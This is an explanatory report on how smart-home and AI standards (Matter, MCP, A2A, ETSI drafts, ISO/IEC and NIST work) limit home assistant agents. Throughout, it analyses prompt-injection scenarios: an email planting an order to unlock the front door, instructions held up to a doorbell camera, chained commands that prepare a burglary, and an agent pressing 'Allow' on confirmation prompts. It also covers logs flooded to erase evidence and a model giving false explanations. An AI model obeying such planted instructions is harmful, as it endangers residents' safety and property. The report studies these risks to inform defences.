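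Confirmation would need the most new text. The lock would have to hold an agent's unlock command, ask a resident's phone directly, and drop the command if no answer came within about a minute. Managed devices provide a rough precedent. When an administrator wants a restriction lifted, its controller sends a request for review. The company's service may then ask the user for consent by email or phone notification, and the device must send an update within an hour, even if it only explains the next step. The user replies outside the controller's own channel, as a resident approving an unlock command should, but a lock would need a much shorter time limit than an hour.

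If the Alliance added a requirement to the specification, it would not automatically apply to locks already in homes. The Matter SDK's *Data model XML files* explains that the test software checks a device against the version of the specification the device declares. A lock that declares version 1.5 doesn't have to satisfy a rule that first appears in 1.7.

### What versions 1.5 and 1.6 changed

Version 1.5, from November 2025, added cameras with live video and remote access, a revised design for garage doors, gates and blinds, and a common format for electricity prices, according to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.5 Introduces Cameras, Closures, and Enhanced Energy Management Capabilities*. A hub that needed a separate link to each maker's camera can now use one. Microwaves & RF's *The Shift to TCP* notes that the standard leaves it to the manufacturer how the camera's AI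 interprets the video. Cameras also give an agent a new source of input. If an assistant interprets a doorbell's video, someone at the door could try to give it instructions by holding them up on a sheet of paper.

Version 1.6, from June 2026, made it easier for several companies' controllers to share a home. Platforms previously shared access between their separate fabrics. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup, Multi-Ecosystem Experiences, and Context-Driven Control* describes an alternative called Joint Fabric, in which several controllers jointly administer one network and can all use every device on it. Sharing 30 devices with three platforms one at a time would take 90 separate grants of access, which is tedious but lets the household withhold a device, such as the lock, from any platform. On a Joint Fabric, the household approves only the three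 controllers. It can also remove a platform more easily, by dropping its controller without changing the devices, which would help if that platform's assistant turned out to be unsafe.

The same release includes a small working example of limited authority, a feature called Thermostat Suggestions. Until now, a thermostat generally carried out any temperature command it received. With this feature, a controller can instead propose one of the thermostat's presets for a limited time, and the thermostat may decline. If a resident has just turned the heating down by hand and another platform suggests turning it up, the thermostat can leave the heating as it is. It must give a standard reason for not following a suggestion.

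Google's *ThermostatTrait.ThermostatSuggestionStruct*, a reference page for app developers, shows what a suggestion contains: an identifying number, a preset, a start time and an expiry time. A third-party code library, tom-code's *Module thermostatsuggestionnotfollowingreason*, lists eight reasons for declining one, including a schedule, a temperature someone has chosen to hold, vacation mode, and an agreement to use less power when the grid is under strain. None of the eight concerns safety or the identity of the sender. The reasons cover conflicts between preferences, which are easier to settle than whether an agent should be giving orders at all.

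Still, the device makes the final decision on a suggestion, using ordinary software that works the same way whichever model sent it. A laboratory could test this by putting the heating on hold, sending a conflicting suggestion, and checking both the temperature and the reason the device reports.

Suggestions limit an agent only if it can't give direct orders instead. A node with operate permission over the thermostat can still set the temperature, and because access entries cover whole clusters, a household can't permit suggestions alone. In June 2026, Google's *ThermostatTrait.AddThermostatSuggestionCommand* still marked the suggestion command as provisional and unavailable to developers. An older feature, described in the thermostat file of Matter.js, may be more useful. A thermostat can let the household set minimum and maximum heating temperatures within the maker's range, and it rejects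 any command outside them, whoever sends it.

### The protocols between the assistant and the controller

An assistant may reach the controller through other software, and two protocols for such links have spread quickly. One of them, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects AI systems to tools. Anthropic published it in November 2024 and transferred it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block had set up under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Under MCP, a program called a server offers a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and an input format. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the assistant's software sends the call. A server for the home could offer a tool called "unlock door" and translate each call into a Matter command.

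Authorisation is optional in the November 2025 version of MCP's specification. A remote server that uses it follows OAuth, the system behind many "sign in with" buttons. The resident logs in and approves a set of permissions, and the assistant's software receives a token to attach to its calls. The server must reject tokens meant for other services, so a token for reading a calendar can't be used to open a door. But each server's developer decides which permissions exist, so one server may have separate permissions for locking and unlocking while another has a single permission to control the home. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. A server can also label a tool as destructive, but the assistant's software must treat the label as unreliable unless it comes from a trusted server.

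Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent pass a task to another, so a family's assistant could ask a delivery company's agent to change a time slot. Google introduced it in April 2025 and transferred it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Each agent publishes a "card" describing its skills and the login methods it accepts, and the operator of the receiving agent decides what a caller may do. A task can pause while the agent waits for further input or authorisation. Developers can use this pause for a confirmation step, but they decide which tasks should pause.

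Both protocols can therefore carry permissions, but they leave most decisions about them to whoever builds the service. Neither requires certification before use, whereas a product must pass the Alliance's tests to carry the Matter logo.

Information about a command's origin is also lost along the way. The assistant's software may record that an instruction came from an email, but the MCP server receives a token showing which account has given access, and the lock receives a node number. For a marker for agent-originated commands to reach the lock, developers would have to preserve it through two translations, and the Alliance would have to agree on its meaning with projects that have different members and rules.

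### Wider reach and a common place for limits

Standards like Matter arguably make household agents more dangerous. When every maker had its own app and commands, a company had to build a separate link for each product its assistant would control. Now one controller can reach the lock, the garage door, the camera and the oven. Shared commands also help attackers, because an email with planted instructions can work regardless of the lock's brand.

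A shared interface lets drafters apply a limit once for all makers. Suppose ten assistants can control 40 locks, each from a different maker. If safety depends on how each assistant behaves with each lock, there are 400 combinations to test, and testers have to start again whenever an AI model changes. If the locks hold back every agent's unlock command until a resident approves it, testing the 40 locks is enough. Separate interfaces also protect less than they appear to, because an agent that can operate a phone can open each maker's app. Without a shared interface, homes would be about as exposed, and drafters would have no common place to set a limit.

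*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) separates technical interoperability, which connects systems, from regulatory interoperability, which makes the rules that apply to them consistent. For household agents, Matter has so far delivered mainly the technical kind. Versions 1.5 and 1.6 gave controllers more devices and an easier way to share them, and neither release announcement mentions AI agents. The objection describes what has already happened, while the reply depends on clauses that the Alliance has yet to write. Matter's access lists, PIN settings and event reports already provide much of what those clauses would need.

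Those clauses would have to be compulsory, since a maker can leave out an optional feature. They would also have to cover other ways to unlock the door. If an assistant can press "unlock" in the lock maker's app, and that app uses the maker's cloud service, a confirmation rule that applies only to Matter commands won't stop the assistant from unlocking the door.

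## Security standards: the European draft for home assistants

Unlike Matter, a security standard usually covers the whole product, including its app and often its cloud service, whichever protocol carries the commands. Europe has had a security standard for consumer devices since 2020 and is finishing another for home assistants.

The 2020 standard, ETSI's EN 303 645, grew out of a British government code of practice. It has 13 provisions and covers toys, smoke detectors, door locks, cameras, appliances and smart home assistants, according to IoT Australia's *ETSI updates standard for consumer IoT devices* (2020). The best-known provisions forbid manufacturers from shipping every unit with the same default password, and require them to accept reports of security flaws and keep their software updated. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, wrote in *Welcoming ETSI’s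 core criteria for consumer IoT security* that it expected regulators to focus on the first three provisions in the near term, and it encouraged manufacturers to treat the others as best practice.

These rules make it harder for a stranger to log in to the lock or the assistant, but they do little about the planted email, because its sender doesn't log in to either.

### Which assistants the new draft covers

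The newer text is ETSI's draft EN 304 631, *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home general purpose virtual assistants* (2026). ETSI wrote it to support the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with software. If a product meets the finished standard, that will count as evidence that it meets the matching parts of the law.

The draft covers products that meet three conditions: they communicate over the public internet, directly or through other equipment; they process spoken or written requests in natural language; and they use those requests to give access to other services or to control connected devices in a home. Smart speakers with a built-in assistant qualify, as do standalone assistants that meet these conditions. The definition doesn't depend on how a product interprets language, so it covers both an old speaker that matches fixed phrases and an agent that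 plans its own steps.

Under the draft, the product can also include a phone app, a gateway and software on the maker's servers, so the rules could cover an order that goes directly from those servers to a shop.

ETSI had already covered part of this subject in a much shorter document, *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things; Requirements for Smart Voice-Controlled Devices* (TS 103 927, 2024). This 22-page Technical Specification extends the consumer baseline to voice devices. ETSI's summary warns that voice devices give attackers more ways in, and that they collect a user's voice and train a model to suit that user. It presents the AI model as a privacy problem and doesn't discuss models that decide, for example, whether to unlock the front door.

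The 2026 draft is 209 pages long, with about 19 pages of requirements and about 80 of test procedures. Each procedure lists the documents the maker must supply, the steps the tester takes, and the conditions for a pass or a fail. Many attempts to regulate AI have no test procedures of this kind.

### Functions that can cause harm

The draft's central term is a "function whose use can cause harm". The term covers any function that can affect people's safety or privacy, or disrupt other devices, services or networks. It also covers functions that can send confidential data, or send or change data that would do damage if someone tampered with it. Unlocking a door qualifies because it affects safety, and reading the family's email aloud qualifies because the email is confidential. Most of the useful things an agent does in a home would also qualify.

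The maker must follow an annex to assign each such function to a low, medium or high impact class. The required protection depends on that class, how the order reaches the product, and where the receiving part of the product is. The draft has four strengths of authentication: Basic, Normal, Enhanced and Strong. ETSI's table of minimum strengths never requires Strong.

| How the order arrives | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
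|---|---|---|---|
| Keypad on the device, in a private home | None | None | Normal |
| Voice, in a private home | None | Basic | Normal |
| Voice, in a hallway shared by several flats | Basic | Normal | Enhanced |
| Home network | Normal | Normal | Enhanced |
| Internet | Normal | Enhanced | Enhanced |

If unlocking an outside door counts as high impact, a resident needs Enhanced authentication to give the order from work and Normal authentication to give it in the kitchen. The difference is reasonable, since a person in the kitchen has usually got past the front door already. Somebody outside could still shout "unlock the door" through an open window. Normal authentication protects against this, for example by recognising the speaker's voice or asking for a PIN. The draft also requires protection against replay at Normal and above, so a recording of the resident shouldn't work.

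The security of spoken orders therefore depends heavily on the impact class. In the low class, a private home needs no authentication for them, so anyone the smart speaker can hear could open the door.

### How strong a PIN is

The draft includes a formula for the chance that someone guesses a code. It divides the number of guesses an attacker can make in a given period by the number of possible codes:

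*p* = (*T* × *f*) / *C*

Here *T* is the period in seconds, *f* is the number of guesses the product allows per second over the long run, and *C* is the number of possible codes. The formula assumes only one code is valid. In ETSI's example, a product with a four-digit PIN accepts three guesses, each taking three seconds, and then makes the user wait an hour. That allows about 72 guesses a day out of 10,000 codes, so an attacker has a 0.7% chance of success each day.

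Matter leaves much of this protection to the lock maker. At Matter's strictest setting, a lock pauses for 255 seconds after each wrong code. By the same formula, an attacker who takes three seconds per guess could make about 335 guesses a day and would have a 3.3% chance of finding the code, more than four times the figure in the ETSI example. At the weakest setting, the attacker could try every code in under nine hours.

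Where the draft says that an assistant must "support" or "use" a security function, the assistant's maker may rely on another product, such as a lock or a phone, to provide it. If the maker relies on a lock's PIN, the strength of the assistant's authentication depends on a setting that the lock's maker chose. The assistant must notify a user when a security function it relies on is unavailable, but the tester checks this only by reading documents from the assistant's maker.

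Households can also weaken the protection. The product must support authentication at the strengths in the table and use it by default, but the test for the default settings allows a resident to choose a weaker configuration by explicitly confirming it during setup. This is sensible for a household that finds PINs a nuisance, but it means that certification covers only the product as sold.

### Whose order is the planted email?

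Suppose a resident asks the kitchen speaker whether any parcels are due. The speaker recognises the resident's voice, and the assistant opens the family's email, where one message contains an instruction to unlock the front door. The draft requires the product to authenticate "entities using functions whose use can cause harm" before the function runs, so whether the door may unlock depends on who counts as using the unlocking function.

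On one reading, the resident counts as the source of the unlock command, because the resident started the conversation and the assistant sent the command as one step in its response. The speaker authenticated the resident at the required strength, so the product still conforms to the standard when the door opens.

On the other reading, the email itself counts as an order. The draft defines "function trigger input" as input from people, devices or services, or the physical surroundings. An email comes from a service and arrives over the internet, so a high-impact function would need Enhanced authentication. The stranger who wrote the email can't provide it, so the door stays shut. This amounts to the rule David C quotes, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever supplied the information it is processing.

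The wording partly supports both readings. The definition of trigger input favours the stricter one, and the authentication table also depends on which part of the product receives that input. But the draft defines a user as someone who interacts with the product directly, and a stranger who emails the family hardly does that. A maker could also argue that the input came from the mail service, which authenticated itself when the resident linked the account.

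In practice, the test procedure would probably enforce only the weaker reading. The maker gives the tester a list of harmful functions, with every way of triggering each one and the authentication that applies. The tester then inspects the product and scans its interfaces for anything missing from the list. Such a scan can find an undocumented network service, but it is unlikely to reveal that a sentence in an email can open the door. A maker who had not considered that an email could trigger the lock would leave it off the list and could pass.

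A short addition would remove the ambiguity by stating that text the assistant reads counts as trigger input from the person who wrote it. A laboratory could check compliance using the same program it would use to test the lock, one that obeys every instruction.

### Filters for hostile input

Another requirement in the draft might seem to stop the email. The product must check that outside input has the expected form and reject it if it doesn't. Where that check can't prevent an incident, the product must also "sanitise" the input by scanning it for a known pattern and removing or altering the dangerous parts.

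ETSI's examples come from conventional software. A field for a year of birth should accept only a whole number between 1900 and the current year. Before sending text to a database, a program should remove any characters that the database would treat as a command. In both cases, the programmer knows in advance what harmful input looks like.

The planted email has no such pattern, because the attacker can reword it endlessly. A note in the draft acknowledges part of this difficulty, saying that a check for broad purposes is typically less specific than a check on a measurement, for example. An assistant that accepts any natural-language request has about as broad a purpose as a product can have.

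Read literally, the requirement still applies, because the email can trigger an incident. But the tester only has to send "common code injection patterns" and assess how the product behaves. An assistant could remove every database command from its input, pass this test, and then follow the email's instructions. ETSI could add planted instructions to the test, but the authentication rule offers better protection because it can keep the door shut even when the model follows those instructions.

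### What testers try and what they only read

For some requirements, the tester tries to make the product fail. For others, the tester checks the maker's paperwork.

| Requirement | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| Access control for harmful functions | Tries to use them without logging in, and to gain extra privileges after logging in |
| No unnecessary permissions | Reads the maker's justification for each permission |
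| Revocable permissions | Grants a permission, revokes it, then tries to use it |
| No audio sent over the internet before the wake word or similar event | Compares the amount of data sent with listening off, with listening on, and after the event |
| A way to mute the microphone or camera | Mutes it and checks whether it still captures anything |
| Unmuting only by hand | Reads the maker's description |

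The audio test shows how much a laboratory can learn without examining a model or knowing how a speaker recognises its wake word. If the speaker sends much more data while listening for the wake word than with listening off, it is probably sending audio too early. However, the draft lets a maker run a rough check for the wake word in the home and a finer one in the cloud, so a false detection may still send a few seconds of conversation to a server.

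The draft's rule on unnecessary permissions, usually called "least privilege", allows only those the product needs for its "intended purpose". This looks like the draft's best defence against an agent with too much power, but the maker defines the purpose, so a company that sells an assistant to "run your whole home" can justify permission to unlock every door. A note also allows a product that doesn't need separate user roles to give the user all the necessary permissions.

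The draft's permissions mainly control who may use the assistant, which is a further problem when the product is an agent. A resident may have good reason to unlock the door through the assistant, but the assistant doesn't need that power while it reads email. One of the draft's notes counts parts of a product as "entities" alongside users, so a maker could give the part that reads email fewer permissions than the resident has. The draft doesn't explicitly require this, and a tester who reads a justification for the resident's permissions might not ask about it.

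The draft's practical test for revocation is a strength, but it has no time limit, so a product that takes ten minutes to cut off access might pass if the tester waits long enough. The test also covers only permissions that the assistant's own system grants. A household that wants to keep the assistant but remove its access to the lock may have to do that in the settings of the lock, which is a different product covered by a different standard.

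### What the logs would show

The logging rules depend on the product's highest-impact function. If that function is medium-impact, the product must record failed logins and failed attempts to use a function, but it needn't record every successful use. If the product has a high-impact function, it must record every attempt, successful or not. The class given to the unlocking function could therefore determine whether the assistant has any record of the door being opened.

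Even the fuller log doesn't have to show why the door opened. ETSI requires it to record that an identity used a function and at what time, but not where the instruction came from. After the planted email, the log could show that the resident's account unlocked the door at 14:05, but the entry would be the same if the resident had asked for it. The lock's own report under Matter has the same gap, so comparing the two records wouldn't help much.

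The maker can also choose how long to keep the evidence. A product with a high-impact function must keep each record for at least 28 days, or until 1,000 newer records exist, or until the product has notified the user that it is about to delete or overwrite the log. Under the second option, an assistant that creates 100 records a day could delete each one after ten days. An attacker who controlled the assistant could push out the record of the unlocking much faster by switching a lamp on and off several hundred times.

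Residents may not see the record anyway. The draft gives users access to logs of failed logins and of captured, transmitted or stored audio and video, where these affect their privacy, but not to a log of every command the assistant has carried out. It also requires an easy way for users to turn logging off. It doesn't require them to do this by hand, so an assistant with access to its own settings might also be able to turn logging off.

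### A button the assistant can't press

The draft's rule for microphones and cameras is stricter. The product must have a way to stop them from capturing anything, such as a cover or a switch. On a physical device, only a "physical human interface" may turn them back on. In ETSI's example, a resident can mute the speaker's microphone from an app but must press a button on the speaker to unmute it.

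This rule suits AI agents very well, although it would be just as useful for a speaker with no AI. The assistant can make the home more private but can't undo that by itself. The rule works the same way for any model, and instructions in an email can't get around it because a person has to press a button. It also inconveniences the household little, since people seldom need to unmute a speaker from another city.

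It has two weaknesses. One is that the test checks only whether the maker's documents show that the physical control is the sole way to unmute. Nobody has to try to unmute the speaker through the app, the cloud service or the assistant. Trying this would take a few minutes, and the draft requires more laborious tests for many features that matter less.

The other gap is in the definition of a physical human interface, which the draft illustrates with a button-like keypad, but also with a touchscreen and a microphone. Read literally, the definition could allow a camera turned off by software to come back on when someone says "turn on the camera" to a microphone that is still working. If the agent can operate whatever is on a device's touchscreen, it might also unmute the device itself. Drafters could close both gaps by requiring a control that software can't operate.

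ETSI could use almost the same wording for doors. The assistant could lock a door at any time, but only a person using a control outside the assistant's reach could unlock it. That control would sometimes have to be on a resident's phone, because people want to let in a plumber while they are at work. This makes it harder to keep the control out of the assistant's reach, especially if the assistant also runs on the phone. Still, with the microphone rule, a European committee has already written a one-way limit of this kind into a draft for home assistants.

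### Harmful orders from the right person

No requirement in the draft's technical chapter mentions AI models or prompt injection. An annex analyses threats, but it is informative, so it adds no requirements. ETSI deals with attacks on AI models in another standard, EN 304 223.

The technical chapter also has no rule about an assistant that makes a bad choice on its own. In the microwave experiment, the person giving the order was authorized to give it, and the agent still hit the cat. The draft would require the product to check who was speaking, protect the command on its way to the appliance, and log the event. A product could do all of this and still close the door on the cat. This limit is natural for a cybersecurity standard, because the law behind it concerns attackers and security failures. The draft's title identifies it as a cybersecurity standard, but a shopper who sees a conformity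 mark on a home assistant may assume the mark covers more than security.

The lack of a rule on confirming actions is more surprising, since confirmation would help against attackers. The draft requires the product to warn a resident who picks a weak password and get explicit confirmation before accepting it, but has no similar rule for opening the front door, turning on the oven in an empty house or spending £500. Authentication shows that the right person is present, but not that they want the particular action.

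The draft also doesn't require a switch that stops the agent from acting. A resident can mute the microphone, but an assistant already working through a list of tasks might carry on. Unplugging the speaker would stop it, but not necessarily the software on the maker's servers. The draft requires the device to resume "connectivity and functionality" when power returns, and the test allows it up to an hour. People want this after a power cut, but after an emergency stop they would probably want the agent to stay off until someone restarts it. A future version would have to distinguish the two cases.

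ETSI could close three of these gaps by adding a few pages of requirements and tests for confirmation, a stop control and the source of each command, all of which would fit a security standard. But a rule that protected the cat would need tests of what the agent chooses to do, and none of the draft's existing procedures could serve as a model for those tests.

### The vote, and a possible shortcut

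In April 2026, ETSI put an interim version of the draft out for consultation, much earlier than is normal for standards, so an AI safety researcher could read it and comment before the national bodies voted. ETSI warned that the draft would probably change substantially before publication in the second half of the year.

*ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reports that ETSI began the formal approval process for 17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards in August. For standards requested by the Commission, ETSI combines the public enquiry and the national vote into one 90-day period. DIN's German project page, *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home general purpose virtual assistants* (2026), lists 19 August as the start of work on adopting the draft as a national standard. If voting opened around then, it closed in mid-November.

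The standard for home assistants had not been published by then. The first standard supporting the Act, a general one on security throughout a product's life, was published on 18 November. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, dated the following day, describes the standards for particular kinds of product as still to come and puts the total in preparation at more than 30. It does not report a result for ETSI's vote.

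The Commission also lists app-controlled door locks among the products covered, along with the cloud services used to manage them. An assistant can bypass Matter by opening the door through the lock maker's app, but a confirmation rule in the security standard for locks could cover the app and the cloud service as well as Matter commands. However, the assistant and the lock would then fall under separate standards, and the drafters of each could assume that the other product will ask the resident to confirm.

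The Connectivity Standards Alliance might be able to act sooner, because it could add a rule on confirmation to its Product Security 1.1 programme without waiting for a vote of national bodies. The programme also covers apps and cloud services. But a maker who disliked the rule could do without the certificate.

The European route is slower, but it leaves less room for national variation. Under the draft's proposed timetable, national standards bodies would announce the standard within three months of publication and adopt it within another six. They would withdraw any conflicting national standard within 18 months of the announcement, which means at most 21 months after publication. A country that wants assistants to ask before unlocking a door would do best to get that rule into the European text.

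## Standards written for AI systems, and who in the supply chain they bind

ETSI's draft for home assistants covers logins, logs and microphones, but not the AI model that processes the family's email. Standards bodies cover models in other documents, most of which apply to all kinds of AI systems, including hospital chatbots and fraud detectors. A smart speaker manufacturer could comply with nearly all of these documents and still sell an assistant that unlocks the front door in response to instructions in an email.

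### Certified companies and certified products

A management system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes. It usually requires managers to set a policy, assess risks, assign responsibilities, audit the work and correct failings. A product standard covers what the product does. Companies can earn certificates for both, and shoppers could easily confuse them. But an auditor who certifies a management system mostly interviews staff and reads records, and may never test the product.

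ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 management system standard for AI from SC 42, the AI committee that ISO and IEC run jointly. SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), lists it among the documents meant for use across industries and records a proposal for a standard on the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems.

Suppose a speaker maker follows ISO/IEC 42001 and records in its risk register that a planted email could open a customer's door. The company adds a filter for suspicious phrases, assigns an engineer to review it every quarter, and accepts the remaining risk. An auditor can confirm that it did all this. Any planted email the filter misses can still open the door, and the company keeps its certificate because the certificate covers its processes.

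The exercise still has some value. The tests in ETSI's draft for home assistants depend on the maker listing every way to trigger a harmful function, and a company with a working risk process is less likely to omit one, such as email.

### ETSI's thirteen principles

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, looks more like a product standard. ETSI first published it as a Technical Specification in April 2025, and it became a European Standard that December after a three-month approval procedure. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) traces the standard partly to a British government code of practice. The standard's 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal.

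| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | Make staff aware of threats; design for security as well as performance; assess threats and manage risks; enable human responsibility |
| Development | Track and protect models and data; secure the infrastructure; secure the supply chain; document data, models and prompts; test |
| Deployment | Inform and support users |
| Maintenance | Provide updates; monitor the system's behaviour |
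| End of life | Dispose of data and models securely |

Under each principle, ETSI lists requirements, worded with "shall", and recommendations, worded with "should". Most of them are actions for an organisation, such as training its staff, keeping an inventory or writing a recovery plan. So despite its title, EN 304 223 belongs mainly with the management system standards, although a few provisions concern the AI system itself.

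One of those few could apply to the planted email. ETSI names indirect prompt injection only in the introduction, but it defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted input, which fits the email well. Companies must ensure that their AI systems are "designed and implemented to withstand" such attacks. Read literally, this requirement rules out an assistant that opens the door in response to a stranger's email.

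But ETSI doesn't say how many attempts a system must withstand, or how often it may fail. A strict assessor would have to reject any assistant that relied on one of the 13 models in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, since attackers beat all of them at least occasionally. Other provisions support a more lenient reading. A company choosing its controls may consider their cost and how much risk it will tolerate, and ETSI notes that AI systems will carry a higher risk even with controls in place. If a model's developer can't fix a threat, it must tell the device maker, who must tell users. A maker might therefore deal with the planted email by putting a warning in the manual.

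The provision on permissions is better suited to agents. Companies must grant an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs for its functions, and must assess the risks. This limits what the assistant may do, whereas the permissions in the draft for home assistants mainly limit who may use it. But if a company advertises that its assistant lets couriers in, the assistant needs permission to unlock the door, and EN 304 223 does not require it to lose that permission while it reads email.

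Designers *should* include ways for people to oversee the system, but this is only a recommendation unless the company counts oversight as one of its risk controls. In that case, it *must* build, verify and maintain technical measures that make the oversight work. For example, a maker who tells an assessor that residents approve every unlocking has to show that the approval step works. The rule gives makers an odd incentive not to claim oversight as a risk control.

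ETSI has also written a method for assessing conformity and a guide with worked examples. It names five of those examples: a customer-service chatbot, a hospital chatbot, a fraud detector, a law firm's research tool, and a model that generates text, audio and images. None of them controls anything in a home. Without reopening the standard, ETSI could add an example to the guide explaining that, for an assistant connected to a lock, "withstand" means that no incoming message can open the door without a resident's approval. However, the guide isn't binding.

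### Explanations, and the drafts for the EU AI Act

IEEE's family of standards on ethics in technology begins with IEEE 7000, which sets out a process for finding and addressing ethical concerns during design. A company can follow that process faithfully and still make a poor decision about the lock. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025), a dissertation comparing approaches to AI governance, describes IEEE's contribution as practical guidance on implementation.

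IEEE 7001, on transparency, is closer to a product standard. It grades autonomous systems from 0 to 5 against requirements an assessor can test, with separate scales for groups such as users and accident investigators. A good manual is enough for a low grade on the users' scale. For a middle grade, a user must be able to ask the system why it just did something and get an immediate explanation.

An assistant could score well on this scale and still open the door because of instructions in an email, then give that reason when the resident asked. The explanation would be very useful after a burglary, since neither the lock's report under Matter nor the log in ETSI's draft has to include the reason. But if the model writes the explanation, the email can also instruct it to give a false one, so a tester would have to compare the explanation with a record kept by ordinary software.

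JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes standards to support EU law and can adopt documents from SC 42. iTeh Standards' catalogue page, *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, lists mostly guidance and background material, including advice on managing risk and an overview of methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It also lists a quality model that gives agreed terms for describing how good an AI system is. A speaker maker could use those terms in a contract with its model supplier, but it would have to choose the minimum figures itself.

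The committee's drafts for the EU AI Act go further. The European Commission asked for standards on subjects including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. The first draft to reach public enquiry, in October 2025, was for a quality management system, which again concerns company processes. For a home assistant, the work on oversight and robustness matters more. A good standard would include tests for two of the Act's requirements: that people can interrupt certain AI systems with a stop button or something similar, and that those systems resist attempts to manipulate them.

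However, these requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software for screening job applicants and AI that serves as a safety component in some products. An ordinary home assistant is usually not in this category, so its maker could ignore JTC 21's drafts on oversight and still sell the assistant legally under the Act.

### Work aimed at agents

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for information on how companies measure and improve the security of AI agents, according to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026). In February NIST launched a programme, described in its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), to support industry-led standards, open protocols for agents, and research on how agents prove their identity. The programme also includes security evaluations, partly so that consumers can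 compare products. Its guidelines are voluntary.

The work on identity could be the most useful part for the home. A Matter lock often can't distinguish an agent's command from a resident's tap in the same company's app. In October, NIST published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second article in a series on agent identity, authentication and authorisation. Matter's drafters could build on a shared method of identifying agents.

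On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft that classifies attacks on AI systems, with a focus on agents, and ways to reduce the damage. It is open for comment until 18 December. The draft sets no requirements for products, but it gives standards writers a common vocabulary, so that laboratories in different countries can use the same name for the same attack.

An IEEE group is writing a standard for AI agents that take the initiative. According to IEEE's *Proactive AI Agent Working Group (CTS/DFESC/PAWG)*, the standard will cover terms, a functional architecture, processes, ways to evaluate the agents, and security considerations. Its scope does not mention limits on what an agent may do without asking.

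An SC 42 project on testing might help. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes a proposed international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for testing generative AI through benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. More than 250 experts were due to meet in Singapore in April to discuss it. A shared method would make it easier for two laboratories to get the same result when testing resistance to prompt injection, but somebody would still have to decide what result is good enough for a system that can open a door. SC 42's parent committee met in São Paulo in May, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists the metaverse, brain-inspired computing and 3D printing among that meeting's highlights, but nothing on agents.

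China has begun national standards projects on AI agents. *Summary of China’s SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026*, by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, lists one on evaluating agents that work with several kinds of input, such as text and images. The Z in the project's number marks it as a guidance document, which companies may consult but needn't follow. SESEC also reports that China's electronics standards institute plans to work on protocols for agents.

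Another Chinese project, which SESEC lists as awaiting approval, would set technical requirements for agents that operate graphical user interfaces by tapping and typing as a person would. It could matter a great deal for phones, because such an agent can work inside another company's app without a special connection to it, and can press "Allow" when the app asks for confirmation. A standard could name the buttons that an agent must leave to the owner. Geopolitechs, which covers China's first policy framework for agents, reports that China also wants to help write the international standards in this area.

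### What the two companies owe each other

Many smart speaker makers don't train their own models. They pay a supplier such as OpenAI or Anthropic, send the user's request to its servers and receive the model's answer. A standard for AI systems therefore has to divide duties between at least two companies.

EN 304 223 makes the most detailed attempt to define who in the supply chain it binds. ETSI defines "Developers" as those who create or adapt an AI model or system, and "System Operators" as those who build one into their own infrastructure and maintain it. In a simple case, a smart speaker's model supplier is the Developer and its manufacturer is the System Operator. A company like Google, which makes both speakers and models, can hold both roles.

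| Subject | Model supplier | Speaker maker |
|---|---|---|
| Threats the supplier can't fix | Must tell the speaker maker | Must tell users |
| Testing | Must test before release; should share the findings | Must re-run evaluations on the model, and test before deployment |
| Documentation | Must keep it; should pass it on | Must justify using a poorly documented model |
| Changes to the model | Should help the speaker maker evaluate them | Must tell users in advance |
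| Compliance by the other company | No specific duty | Must investigate the supplier; should ensure that it follows the standard |

The standard binds only companies that choose to follow it. The speaker maker can conform even if its supplier does not, as long as it has investigated the supplier. It must also evaluate the model again, but has no right to see the supplier's own test results. A large company can demand those results in a contract, but a small one probably has to accept the supplier's usual terms.

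The roles can also overlap. A speaker maker that builds an assistant around a rented model has arguably created an AI system, which would make it a Developer too. ETSI makes "Developers and/or System Operators" responsible for making human oversight work. If the supplier offers a confirmation feature in its software and the speaker maker leaves it switched off, each company could say the other was responsible, unless their contract settled the matter.

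ETSI also requires Developers to publish digital fingerprints of the model components they hand over, so that recipients can check that the components are genuine. A maker can do this check for a model that runs on the speaker, but not for one it rents on someone else's servers, because it never receives the file.

Some of SC 42's work could help speaker makers get information from model suppliers. SESEC (2025) lists a project, ISO/IEC 25623, on a common framework for describing machine learning models. If suppliers used the same format, a small speaker maker could compare their models and would know what to ask for. If every speaker maker had to ask for the same document, a supplier might find it easier to publish it once than to refuse each request.

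### The case for regulating the model

An opponent of device standards could still argue that they regulate the wrong company, because the agent's decisions come from the model. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the success rate of attacks was 17 times higher against the weakest model than against the strongest. A company that makes smart speakers can't inspect the training of a model it rents, and may not know when the supplier changes the model. Far fewer companies supply leading models than make smart devices, so a requirement on suppliers would reach more homes with fewer inspections.

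Device rules also check one command at a time, while an agent can do harm with a series of commands that are each harmless on their own. A planted email might tell the assistant to switch off the hall camera, turn down the volume of the alarm, and report by email when the family's calendar is empty. A household could reasonably allow each action without confirmation. Stopping the series requires recognizing its purpose, and in this home only the model can do that.

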